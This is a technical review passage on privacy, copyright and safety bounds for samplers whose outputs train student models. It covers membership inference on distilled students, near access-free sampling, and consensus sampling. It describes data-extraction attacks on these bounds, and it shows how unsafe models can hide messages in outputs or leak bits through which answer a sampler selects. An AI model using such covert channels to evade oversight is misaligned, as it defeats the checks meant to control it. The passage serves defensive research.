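On hospital discharge summaries at ε = 10, InvisibleInk reached a MAUVE score of 0.72 with eight model evaluations per token and 0.75 with 32. The 2024 method reached 0.70 with 128. The same language model scored 0.69 without access to the private summaries, so using them raised the score by at most 0.06 in these tests. Vinod and colleagues also trained a classifier on 500 synthetic Yelp reviews in 50 categories. It was right 33.0% of the time, compared with 29.4% for one trained on the 2024 method's text and 2% for guessing. They warn that poor text can do well on such tests if it contains the right keywords.

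Private prediction can also protect a collection of documents that a language model searches when it answers questions. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) uses private prediction to write a synthetic version of such a collection. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the model can search the synthetic version any number of times without further privacy loss.

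### Students of teachers without noise

Some defences rely on distillation alone, on the grounds that the student never receives a private record. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested this idea with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker trains many teachers on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without, and distils each into a student. The attacker measures how strongly the students from each half predict the target's correct label, and checks which half the student under attack resembles more.

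The tests used photographs (CIFAR-10), shopping records, hospital records and Wikipedia text, with a small GPT-2-type language model for the text. For the photographs, the teacher trained on 30,000 images and the student on 14,725 others, after near-duplicates were removed. Distillation lowered the attack's average success but left many records exposed. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on photographs, less than 5 on shopping records and less than 4 on hospital records. Records that were easy to detect through the teacher also tended to be easier to detect through the student.

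Information about a record can pass through answers to questions that appear unrelated to it. For one target, a photograph of a red parrot, Jagielski and colleagues selected the ten student images whose predictions depended most on whether the parrot was in the teacher's data. Only two showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to label them as birds. Using only the predictions on these ten images, the attack correctly inferred whether the parrot was in the teacher's data 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing private records and their near-duplicates from a transcript therefore does not remove all traces of them.

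The data-processing inequality implies that the best possible attack on the student is no stronger than the best possible attack on the teacher. Distillation alone guarantees nothing more, and this gives the student little protection if the teacher has no privacy bound. In practice, training a student can make leaked information easier to use. An attack on the student did better than one that used only the teacher's predictions on the images used to train the student, although those predictions were the student's only source of information about the private data.

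Each student in the experiments learned from one teacher's full probabilities for every label, which contain more information than a sampled answer, so the results do not measure leakage from an ensemble sampler. The attack succeeded less when those probabilities were made more extreme, and so closer to a single label. A student trained on sampled answers from many models might leak much less, but without noise or clipping those answers have no finite ε guarantee, so distillation alone does not prove privacy.

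### The price compared with private training

The main alternative to private prediction is to train the model privately. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits each record's influence on every training step and adds Gaussian noise. The finished model can then answer any number of questions, whereas private prediction with a fixed ε becomes less accurate as the number of answers grows.

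Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, measured when private training becomes a better choice than private prediction. For handwritten digits, their private prediction method used 256 models trained on disjoint data and returned each label with a probability proportional to e^(β · votes). For B answers with a total ε and δ = 0, they set β = ε/B. If all 256 models agree and ε = 1, the method returns their label almost always for 10 answers, 59% of the time for 100, and 29% of the time for 200.

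In Van der Maaten and Hannun's experiments on digits at ε = 1 and δ = 0, private training was more accurate than private prediction from about 80 answers on. With δ at one in 100,000, it was at least as accurate for any number of answers. On CIFAR-10, where they used 16 larger models, DP-SGD was more accurate after about five answers. Even at ε = 5, the better of the two approaches was at least 30% less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a model without privacy, which scored 86.6%. They note that their privacy accounting may be too pessimistic for private prediction because it ignores how far the models agree.

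Training a student changes this comparison, because the privacy loss then depends on the length of the transcript, and users' later questions add nothing to it. Private prediction can then compete with private training if a short transcript is enough, or if there is too little private data to train on. With 1,024 news items and ε = 1, Amin and colleagues generated examples by private prediction and also with a language model that they had fine-tuned by DP-SGD. A student with 16 examples in its prompt scored 80.1% when they came from private prediction and 68.1% when they came from the fine-tuned model, even though the fine-tuned model was about four times as large. On the full dataset, the fine-tuned model produced the better training data. Ponomareva and colleagues likewise conclude that, for text in general, private fine-tuning gives the best quality when there is enough data and computing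 power.

In theory, private prediction can need far less data than private training, but a student may lose this advantage. Dwork and Feldman consider learning a cut-off, such as the temperature above which a machine fails, from N possible values. If some cut-off fits perfectly and δ = 0, a single private prediction with error rate α needs on the order of ln(1/α)/(αε) examples, however large N is. Private training needs at least on the order of log(N)/(αε). A student of private predictions is a privately trained model, so the larger requirement applies to it, with ε now the total for the transcript. An owner with public examples of the inputs may avoid this requirement, since the lower bound is for training without them.

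In a newer approach, privacy loss doesn't grow with each token. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes EPSVec, which computes how a language model's internal activity differs between private texts and texts the model wrote itself. It clips this difference, adds Gaussian noise once, and adds the result to the model's activity at every token. The noisy difference is already private, so everything the model writes with it is post-processing, and the owner can generate a transcript of any length for a student at the same ε.

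## A student of a near access-free sampler: bounds on copying

A sampler can limit copying without the noise and budgets used to protect private records. Two models trained on different books will rarely have memorised the same page, so a rule that favours answers on which they agree will seldom reproduce a page that only one has memorised. Near access-freeness expresses this as a bound on each answer. The bound guarantees much less about a student, because the student learns from many answers and the sampler does not compensate for the number it gives.

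### The definition and the event bound

To prove infringement under United States law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues build their definition on these two elements. For each copyrighted work C, someone chooses a safe model, safe_C, that had no access to C. A model p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, for every prompt x, every work C and every answer y,

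p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

A weaker version lets k vary with the prompt and writes it k_x. Let V_C be the set of answers substantially similar to C. Summing the inequality over V_C gives the event bound:

p(V_C | x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(V_C | x).

Suppose the safe model would write a particular 100-token passage by accident with probability 2^−400. With k = 10, the sampler writes it with probability at most 2^−390. The bound gives no protection if the prompt contains the passage and asks for it to be repeated, because the safe model would then copy it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting text into a word processor, which nobody would call a violation by the software.

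The most direct way to get safe models is to train one per work on all the data except that work, but this takes far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two shards and train q₁ on one and q₂ on the other. If a work occurs in only one shard, the model trained on the other shard is safe for it. If a work may occur in up to m items, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one shard must lack it.

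### Two models and their overlap

The first sampler, CP-Δ (CP stands for copy protection and Δ for the chosen divergence), gives each answer a probability in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of these minima over all answers, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. Because the minimum is never larger than either model's probability, p(y | x) is at most 1/Z(x) times each of them. The sampler is therefore near access-free with

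k_x = −log₂ Z(x) = −log₂(1 − total variation).

No other rule has a smaller k_x for the same two models. If p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} for every answer, summing over all answers gives 1 ≤ 2^k · Z(x). If no answer has positive probability under both models, Z(x) is 0 and no finite k satisfies this inequality.

Vyas and colleagues illustrate the rule with two models that have each memorised a different text and output it half the time. The rest of the time, both draw from the same distribution of ordinary answers.

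| Answer | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | CP-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorised text B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary answers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

CP-Δ never emits either memorised text, although each model emits its own half the time. The total variation distance is 1/2, so the bound k is 1 bit. The bound is tight because every ordinary answer is exactly twice as likely under the sampler as under either model.

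The total variation distance between the sampler and either model is at most the distance between the two models, so the sampler stays close to both when they largely agree. If q₁ and q₂ differ only in the 1% of the time when each outputs its own memorised text, the sampler is within 1% of both. It copies at most 1/0.99 times as often as a model without access to the work.

A version for KL divergence replaces the minimum with the geometric mean √(q₁ · q₂). It gives the same result in the example.

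### Accepting or rejecting whole answers

It is impractical to compute Z(x) for long answers, since the sum runs over every possible text. CP-k avoids the sum by drawing complete answers and checking them. It can start from any model p, including one trained on all the data:

1. Draw an answer y from p.
2. Compute log₂(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) for every safe model q.
3. Return y if none of these values exceeds the threshold k. Otherwise go back to step 1.

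Discarding some answers makes the others more likely, so the sampler's bound is looser than the threshold k. If one round accepts its candidate with probability Z(x), the sampler is near access-free with k + log₂(1/Z(x)). A threshold that rejects half the candidates adds one bit to the bound and requires, on average, one extra draw.

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. They added many copies of two other images, about 2% of the new training set in total, and put each image's copies in a different shard. The model trained on everything reproduced both images, and each shard's model reproduced its own. The log-ratios fell into two separate groups, and the higher group contained all the copies and nothing else. With a threshold of 500 bits, the sampler rejected 3.5% of the candidates, and none of 2,000 images it produced was a copy.

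The proven k of just under 501 bits is still useful because images contain far more information than that. The best models need about 7,680 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image, so a safe model would produce a particular one with probability of about 2^−7680. Under the proven bound, that probability is still below 2^−7000. This estimate covers only exact copies, and a recognisable near-copy could be far more likely.

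In their text experiments, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on two parts of C4, a large collection of web pages, and applied CP-Δ to each next token. The loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, and the entropy measures how uncertain it is about the next token.

| Parameters per model | Loss of one model | Loss with CP-Δ | Average k per token | k as a share of entropy |
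|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.87 | 3.78 | 0.508 | 13% |
| 350 million | 3.20 | 3.16 | 0.228 | 7% |

The combined models predicted text slightly better than their members did. Vyas and colleagues also extrapolate from tokens to passages. If the safe model's probability for a passage shrinks by a factor of 2^H per token, where H is the entropy, the upper bound on the sampler's probability shrinks by 2^(H − k) per token, so copying would become exponentially less likely as the passage gets longer. They call this a crude interpretation, as it assumes k is close to its average at every token. That assumption is least likely to hold for a memorised passage, where one model gives the next token a probability near 1 and the other does not.

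### How the guarantee differs from private prediction

Vyas and colleagues name three differences between near access-freeness and private prediction. In near access-freeness, the probabilities cover only the answers of a finished model, while in private prediction they also cover the randomness in training it. Whoever applies near access-freeness can choose the safe model used for comparison, while private prediction always uses the same procedure on a neighbouring dataset. Near access-freeness limits only increases in probability, while private prediction also limits decreases.

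The last difference explains why the sampler needs no added noise. Suppose q₁ outputs text A once in 100 answers and q₂ does so once in 10,000, and the reverse holds for text B. CP-Δ outputs each text about once in 10,000 answers, which is about 1.01 times as often as the model without access to that text. Under a two-sided bound, the sampler would also have to stay close to the model with access. The two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 100, so any sampler's probability would differ from at least one of them by a factor of 10 or more.

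Private prediction implies near access-freeness if the safe model for C is the same procedure run without C. The converse is false, so near access-freeness does not protect the models behind the sampler. Anyone who runs CP-Δ needs q₁ and q₂, which together may contain all the training data, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge. A student can run without them, which is a practical reason to train one, but the theory does not limit what the student's weights contain.

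### Prompts that defeat the bound

Cohen proves that a model built by CP-Δ can reproduce a whole work in response to a prompt that contains none of its protected text. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, so anyone may summarise the ideas of a children's book in a prompt. The proof builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke and uses a training algorithm that also stores each work in a lookup table, indexed by a summary of its ideas.

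Suppose a work with a unique summary is in the first shard. Given the summary, q₁ looks up the work and returns it with probability 1. The second model has no entry for the summary, so it uses an ordinary language model instead, which gives every text a nonzero probability, perhaps 2^−1000 for this one. The smaller of the two probabilities is then 2^−1000 for the work and 0 for every other answer. CP-Δ rescales these values to sum to 1, so it returns the work with certainty.

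This doesn't contradict the theorem about CP-Δ. On this prompt Z(x) is 2^−1000 and k_x is 1,000, so the event bound allows any probability of copying up to 1. The guarantee is weakest when the models hardly overlap, because rescaling can then turn a tiny shared probability into a probability of 1. CP-k with a moderate threshold would reject the work every time and might never return anything. A sampler that abstains when the overlap is too small would avoid both outcomes.

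Cohen's second theorem concerns models with the same k for every prompt. Its simplest case, k = 1, is the bit-by-bit model from the discussion of composition, with a fair coin as the safe model. If the training data begin with a capital C in ASCII, the model returns 01000011 over the first eight prompts, and 8,000 prompts recover a page of 1,000 characters.

A smaller k makes the user repeat each prompt more times but doesn't prevent the user from recovering the data. With k = 0.1, the model can return the correct bit with probability 2^0.1 × 0.5, or about 53.6%. A user who repeats each prompt about 7,000 times and takes the majority answer can recover a dataset of a million bits, with at most a 1% chance of any error. Cohen adds that a model could hide each bit in ordinary text by slightly biasing a hash, a short number computed from the text.

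Cohen calls a training algorithm tainted if one fixed user can copy from any dataset while knowing only the ideas of a work in it. Such a user cannot be blamed for the copying, since nobody can know the contents of all possible datasets in advance. Cohen argues that a definition of copyright protection must exclude tainted algorithms, and both constructions show that near access-freeness does not. The constructions are contrived, however, and ordinary training does not build lookup tables on purpose. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

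Cohen draws evidence about more ordinary models from VA3, an attack on image models that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi published in 2024. The attacker repeats a short prompt and keeps the image most similar to a chosen target. In one test, a single query with the target's original caption produced an infringing image 0.4% of the time, and repeated queries raised this to 13.6%. With prompts tuned to the model's weights, the two rates were 8.5% and 77.4%. Cohen considers the single-query rates more important because they show that a short prompt with no protected expression can make a supposedly protected model copy.

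Cohen also has reservations about the experiments. The code kept a fixed share of the candidates, those with the lowest log-ratios, instead of fixing the threshold k, so the theorem about CP-k does not apply as stated. The formal attacker already knows the target and could ask the model to repeat it, though the actual prompts did not do this. The results also do not cover models with one k for all prompts. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k.

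### What the bound says about a student

A student with exactly the sampler's distribution of answers on every prompt would have the same k_x for each prompt, because the definition depends only on those distributions. It would also copy in response to the same prompts. But training on a finite transcript gives only an approximation, and an inexact student needs a new proof because it may be close to the sampler on average and still give one memorised passage far too much probability.

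If the safe model would write the passage with probability 2^−400 and k is 10, then by the event bound, the chance that any of a billion answers in the transcript contains the passage is at most about 2^−360. A student that recites it has therefore almost certainly either assembled it from smaller pieces or memorised it before distillation began. The sampler cannot prevent earlier memorisation, so a pretrained student may still reproduce text it copied from its pretraining data.

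A student might learn to recite a book from the sampler's answers even if no single answer contains enough of the book to infringe. With k = 50, the bound allows the sampler to return with certainty any ten-token fragment that the safe model would write with probability 2^−40. Ten thousand such answers could together contain a book of 100,000 tokens.

By post-processing, one can compare the student with another student, trained in the same way on the safe model's answers to the same prompts. For a work in the first shard, this other student learns from q₂. After N answers,

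P(the sampler's student copies C) ≤ 2^(Nk) · P(the safe model's student copies C).

If k varies with the prompt, the exponent is the sum of the k_x. The prompts are the same for both students, so both may learn C from a prompt that quotes it, and this does not count against the sampler in the inequality.

No better factor is possible for near access-free samplers in general, because the transcript of Cohen's bit-by-bit model is a complete copy of the training data, and a student may memorise it.

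Vyas and colleagues do not estimate how quickly this factor cancels the protection, but the C4 results allow a crude estimate. For the larger models, k was about 7% of the entropy per token, so 100 tokens of transcript add as much to the exponent as about seven tokens of an ordinary passage subtract. If the safe model's student would write a given 100-token passage about as rarely as the entropy implies, the bound reaches 1 after 100/0.07, or about 1,400, training tokens, which is a few pages of text. From then on, the theorem no longer rules out that the student recites the passage every time.

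A sampler could in principle keep the total small. To hold the factor at 2^100 over 100,000 answers, the average k per answer must be at most 0.001. Since CP-Δ already has the smallest possible k_x, the two models would have to be within about 0.07% of each other in total variation on a typical prompt, measured over whole answers, and there would then be little need to combine them with a sampler. Private prediction is another option if the work occurs in only one record, because its ε already covers the whole transcript.

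In practice, students memorise less than the factor 2^(Nk) allows. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts and distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion. They counted a text as memorised if a model given the first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the texts and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size trained directly on the texts memorised 0.17%. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher memorised but the directly trained model did not, the student memorised only 18.

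That student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. When Borkar and colleagues instead trained the student on text the teacher generated, it inherited 2.7 times as many of the texts specific to the teacher. Training on a transcript of sampled answers is closer to this second, riskier method. The experiments cannot show how much text passes to a student through answers that contain no copies, because they did not use a near access-free sampler and the teacher and student shared a dataset. They also used 256 million training tokens, about 180,000 times as many as the crude estimate allows before the bound becomes vacuous.

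### Newer samplers

Most work since 2023 has tried to make the sampler itself practical. Applying CP-Δ to one token at a time, as in the C4 experiment, takes little compute but gives weak protection to long passages. Suppose that at every token of a memorised passage, q₁ gives the correct token probability 99%, q₂ gives it 10%, and both give the rest to the same alternative. The smaller probabilities are 0.10 for the memorised token and 0.01 for the alternative, so after normalisation the sampler outputs the memorised token 91% of the time. It reproduces 20 tokens in a row with probability 15%, while q₂ would do so once in 10^20 attempts. The sampler is only about 9 times as likely as q₂ to output each memorised token, but more than 10^19 times as likely to output all 20.

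CP-Fuse reduces this problem by weighting each model at every token and giving less influence to the one that has dominated the text so far. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) prove a balancing property for the next token. If q₁ has given the text so far a higher probability than q₂, either the expected log-probabilities of the extended text become equal under both models, or the sampler draws the token from q₂ alone. In the second case, the sampler can continue a passage memorized by q₁ only if q₂ would generate the same words.

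Abad and colleagues trained each model for 50 passes over its own 3,000 examples, so that it memorised them almost perfectly. They then prompted the samplers with the beginnings of those examples and measured the longest exact matches. The table gives the average match length, in characters, for the worst 5% of cases in the first shard. CP-Δ here is the token-wise version with the geometric mean.

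| Sampler | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the shard | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Model trained on the other shard | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| Token-wise CP-Δ | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

CP-Fuse copied almost as little as a model that had never trained on the examples, and its code passed about as many tests as the original models' code. However, its balancing property concerns averages at each step and does not give a fixed k, so for a student of CP-Fuse there is no k to multiply by N. The property also still assumes that no protected work is in both shards.

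*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) aims to put a fixed limit on the sampler's total KL divergence from a safe model over each answer. It combines a capable model that may have memorised copyrighted books with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The same safe model serves for every work, so nobody has to divide the capable model's training data. At each token, the sampler stays as close to the capable model as it can without exceeding a limit on its KL divergence from the safe one. The resulting distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions. Any part of the limit that a token leaves unused carries over to later tokens, and the limits for the whole answer add up to a budget K.

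The budget also depends on the prompt. If the capable model assigns much higher probability to some of the prompt's tokens than the safe model does, it may have memorised the source, so the sampler deducts from the budget before the answer begins. The safe model then writes the first tokens by itself. This step was introduced by He and colleagues after they found that copied passages usually begin early in an answer.

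The comparison used Llama 3.1 70B as the capable model, a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, and settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying. Anchored Decoding got 53% of its factual claims right, compared with 44% for the best rival, 20% for CP-Fuse and 9% for the safe model alone. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because its design assumes two equally capable models. Anchored Decoding ran only about 1.1 times slower than the 70-billion-parameter model alone.

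The main version of this guarantee bounds an average, so it permits occasional copying. Let Q be the probability that the safe model's answer contains a certain passage. By the data-processing inequality, the sampler's probability is at most about (K + 1) / log₂(1/Q). With K = 20 and Q = 2^−400, that is about 5%. Under a ratio bound with k = 20, the limit would be 2^−380. Vyas et al. get a similar bound on the probability of an event from KL divergence only by assuming that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average. He et al. also offer a worst-case version with a ratio bound, which produced more fluent text at the same level of copying but was less accurate on facts.

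For a student, the number of answers matters more than the difference between the two versions. KL budgets also add up over a transcript, and for this passage both kinds of bound become vacuous at 20 answers, when the total budget reaches 400 bits.

### The legal dispute

Whether courts should care about near access-freeness is contested. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in an objection that Cohen quotes, argue that it gets the role of access wrong. A defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that the same text would have come from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, because if a model produces a close copy of a text in its training data, the defendant had access to that text through the model, regardless of what a hypothetical safe model would do. Any legal value of near access-freeness must come from the event bound, which can make similar outputs unlikely.

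*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* objects that such bounds are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because the law allows and even encourages many uses of existing works. Anyone may use facts and ideas, and fair use can cover extensive borrowing. In 1994, the Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew, whose parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" used significant parts of the song. A model without access to the song would almost never write that parody, so neither would a near access-free sampler.

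A more permissive choice of safe model does not solve this. Suppose the safe model for the song has learned it well and writes only lawful parodies. The sampler must also stay close to the safe models for all other works. If even one of them never learned the song, that model gives the parody a low probability, and the sampler suppresses it. The sampler can therefore use the song only if all the safe models are allowed to learn from it.

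The bounds are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. A model trained on the portraits might infringe Goldsmith's copyright without having had access to the photograph. If one shard contains the photograph and the other contains a portrait, neither shard's model is safe for the photograph.

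Cohen replies that the aim is a condition sufficient to prevent infringement, and that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. Such a condition can be too strict and still prevent infringement, but it cannot be too lenient. The guarantee under Cohen's own definition therefore comes from differentially private training on data in which no protected expression occurs in more than one item. Vyas and colleagues leave open how far courts will accept their approach, and they leave lawyers and model makers to choose k and the safe model case by case.

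Distillation can also lead to indirect copying. If an answer in the transcript contains protected expression, a student that repeats it may infringe even though it was never trained on the original. Short extracts raised a related problem in the dispute over Google's book search, where authors complained that users could assemble whole books from them. According to *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, the court rejected the complaint only because Google had limited the number of extracts and blocked some pages altogether. Near access-freeness by itself sets no such limit on how many answers a distillation program may collect.

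## A student of a consensus sampler: bounds on unsafe answers

Near access-freeness limits the copying of known works. Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, extends the idea to any harmful answer, including one whose harm nobody can find by inspecting it. A picture may carry a secret message in its pixels, and a program that runs correctly may contain a planted security hole. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect some of these hidden messages. The sampler therefore compares the probabilities that several models assign to an answer, instead of inspecting the answer itself, and favours answers that enough of the models could have given. This bounds the chance that each answer is unsafe, and summing over the answers bounds the chance that a transcript contains an unsafe one, but neither bound covers a student trained to imitate the sampler.

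### The algorithm

The operator has n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the sampler makes up to R attempts:

1. It picks one of the n models at random and draws a complete answer y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the n models assigns to y. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all n.
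3. If it accepts y, it returns y. After R rejections it abstains.

With s = 1, accepted answers have the same distribution as under CP-Δ, the rule that Vyas and colleagues designed against copying.

Suppose two safe models choose between the ordinary answers A and B, while a third model always gives the unsafe answer X. The operator sets s = 2.

| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Unsafe model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
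|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 60% |
| X | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 3 in a billion |

The sampler draws X a third of the time and almost always rejects it. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, so with R = 5 attempts the sampler abstains with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

### Why the risk is bounded

Write g(y) for the average of the s smallest probabilities of y. One attempt draws y with a probability equal to the average of all n models and accepts it with probability g(y) divided by that average. The average cancels, so an attempt returns y with probability g(y). The sum of g(y) over all answers is Z, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the sampler abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Its overall probability of returning y is

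q(y) = [1 − (1 − Z)^R] / Z · g(y) ≤ R · g(y).

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of R attempts succeeds is at most R · Z.

Now take any s of the models. Their average probability for y is at least g(y), since g(y) averages the s smallest values. Summing over an unsafe set U gives

q(U) ≤ R · (average probability of U under those s models).

Choosing the s safest models gives R-robustness. If each of these models has risk at most r, the sampler's risk is at most R · r. The proof assumes nothing about the other n − s models, so the bound holds even if they were designed together with full knowledge of the safe ones.

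Like any ratio bound, this one is useful only when the baseline risk r is tiny. In a talk on the method, Kalai guessed that current models might have a 5% chance of complying with a user who tries to get around their safeguards, and a multiple of 5% is too high to be useful. The bound works better for a particular hidden message or planted vulnerability, because a safe model should very rarely produce it by accident.

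No other rule achieves a better trade-off between risk and abstention. A sampler that never abstains and differs from g(y)/Z must give some answer y with probability greater than g(y)/Z. The s models least likely to give that y have an average probability of g(y), so the sampler gives y more than 1/Z times as often as they do on average. The smallest possible factor is therefore 1/Z without abstention, and 1/Z times the probability of answering with it. With Z = 0.1 and R = 5, the exact factor is 4.1, slightly below the 5 in the theorem.

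### Two small tests

Kalai and colleagues first tested the sampler on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source generated each bit with a fair coin toss, and the other produced a 1 with probability 0.52. An unsafe source also used fair coin tosses, except at between 1 and 16 secret positions, where it fixed the bits to spell a message. The researchers ran 20,000 trials per setting and plotted the results as curves. The approximate values below come from the formula for q(y) with R = 5.

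| Length of hidden message | Chance that a fair coin matches it | Random choice among the three sources | Consensus sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| 4 bits | 6.3% | 38% | 13% |
| 8 bits | 0.4% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 16 bits | 0.0015% | 33% | 0.003% |

For a one-bit message, the sampler does not reduce the risk, because half of all safe strings contain the "message" anyway. For a 16-bit message, it reduces the risk by a factor of about 10,000 compared with choosing a source at random.

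The second test used images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, the unsafe source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 images. The consensus sampler never returned such an image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the confidence interval for the unsafe rate reaches 12%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the test. The two safe sources were the same model, which makes agreement between them as easy as possible.

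### Overlap and long answers

The overlap of a set of models is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any of them assigns. When most of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s, whatever probabilities the unsafe models assign. With two safe models out of three, for example, the second-smallest of the three probabilities for each answer is at least the smaller of the two safe ones, so Z is at least half the safe models' overlap. If that overlap is 20%, Z is at least 0.1 and the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe models can make the sampler abstain almost every time by assigning zero probability to every ordinary answer.

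Small differences in style between models reduce their overlap as answers get longer. The two safe sources of random bits overlap by 87% at 64 bits, but the overlap would be 11% at 6,400 bits and below one in a million at 64,000. Vyas and colleagues had found little overlap on long texts even between language models trained in exactly the same way. They measured 0.228 bits per token for their larger models, which guarantees an overlap of only about one in seven million for an answer of 100 tokens. The true overlap may be much higher. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good language model adapts to the text so far. If the first half of an answer follows one punctuation style, both models will probably continue in it, whatever each would have chosen at the start.

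Narang and colleagues ran the sampler on four fine-tuned models with up to 20 attempts per prompt, and found that how often it returned an answer depended heavily on the type of answer. With s = 1, it returned between 321 and 326 answers out of 360 when sorting short requests by intent in a fixed format, but only one or two out of 80 on open medical questions. Some of the four models had been trained on sound medical advice and the others on harmful advice, so a single model that differed from the others could block nearly every answer.

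In one test, three of the four models had trained on the same sound advice. Setting s = 3 raised the number of medical answers to 78 out of 80, one of which was harmful. The theorem does not explain this good result. The three models trained on sound advice gave harmful advice in 10 of 240 answers, and the theorem's bound is 20 times that rate, or 83%.

Kalai and colleagues suggest deliberately building in overlap. Large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model that composes the answer, or developers could train all the models to stay close to one standard distribution. Another option is to multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, with a ceiling of 1. This makes abstention far rarer, but the risk bound grows by the same factor.

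### Leakage through harmless answers

An unsafe model can influence which harmless answer the sampler returns. Suppose the third model in the first example stops giving X and always answers A. The average of the two smallest probabilities is then 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so A makes up 71% of the returned answers. If the third model always answers B, A's share falls to 29%. Over many prompts, the returned answers can carry a message to someone who knows the code, at about 0.14 bits per answer.

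Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per call beyond what the safe models reveal themselves. They show that a different procedure has exactly the same output distribution:

1. The safe models write R answers, each drawn from a safe model picked at random.
2. A selector that knows all n models goes through the answers in order. It accepts each y with a probability of g(y) divided by the safe models' average probability for y, which is never more than 1.
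3. The procedure returns the first accepted answer, or abstains if there is none.

Each step of the selection returns y with probability g(y), as one attempt of the real sampler does. The unsafe models affect only the selector's choice, which is a whole number from 1 to R + 1 and so carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits when R = 5.

For a fixed prompt, this limits the mutual information between a secret and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The limit does not carry over when the prompt may also be related to the secret. For that case, Kalai and colleagues use maximal leakage, which measures how much an observer's best guess about the secret can improve. They prove that the sampler adds at most log₂(R + 1) bits to this leakage.

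Under the alternative procedure, every answer in a transcript could have come from a safe model, but the unsafe models may have selected it from a short list.

### A million calls

Suppose the safe models have risk r = 10⁻⁹, Z is 0.1 on every prompt, and R is 5. Someone calls the sampler a million times to collect training data for a student and drops the abstentions.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
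|---|---|---|
| Risk per call | R · r | at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abstention rate | (1 − Z)^R | 59% |
| Answers kept | N · [1 − (1 − Z)^R] | about 410,000 |
| Risk per kept answer | r / Z | at most 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of any unsafe answer in the transcript | N · R · r | at most 0.5% |
| Influence of the unsafe models | N · log₂(R + 1) | at most 2.6 million bits |

The risk per kept answer is higher than the risk per call because dropping abstentions spreads the same total risk over fewer answers. The 0.5% limit for the whole transcript does not depend on Z. If Z were one in a million on some prompts, an answer kept there could be unsafe with probability 0.1%, but the sampler would almost never return an answer. Repeating a call until it returns an answer removes this protection, because each repetition adds R more attempts.

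The training data therefore probably contain no individual answer that belongs to U. But 2.6 million bits is about 320 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. Kalai and colleagues list the build-up of leakage and unsafe answers over repeated calls as a limitation.

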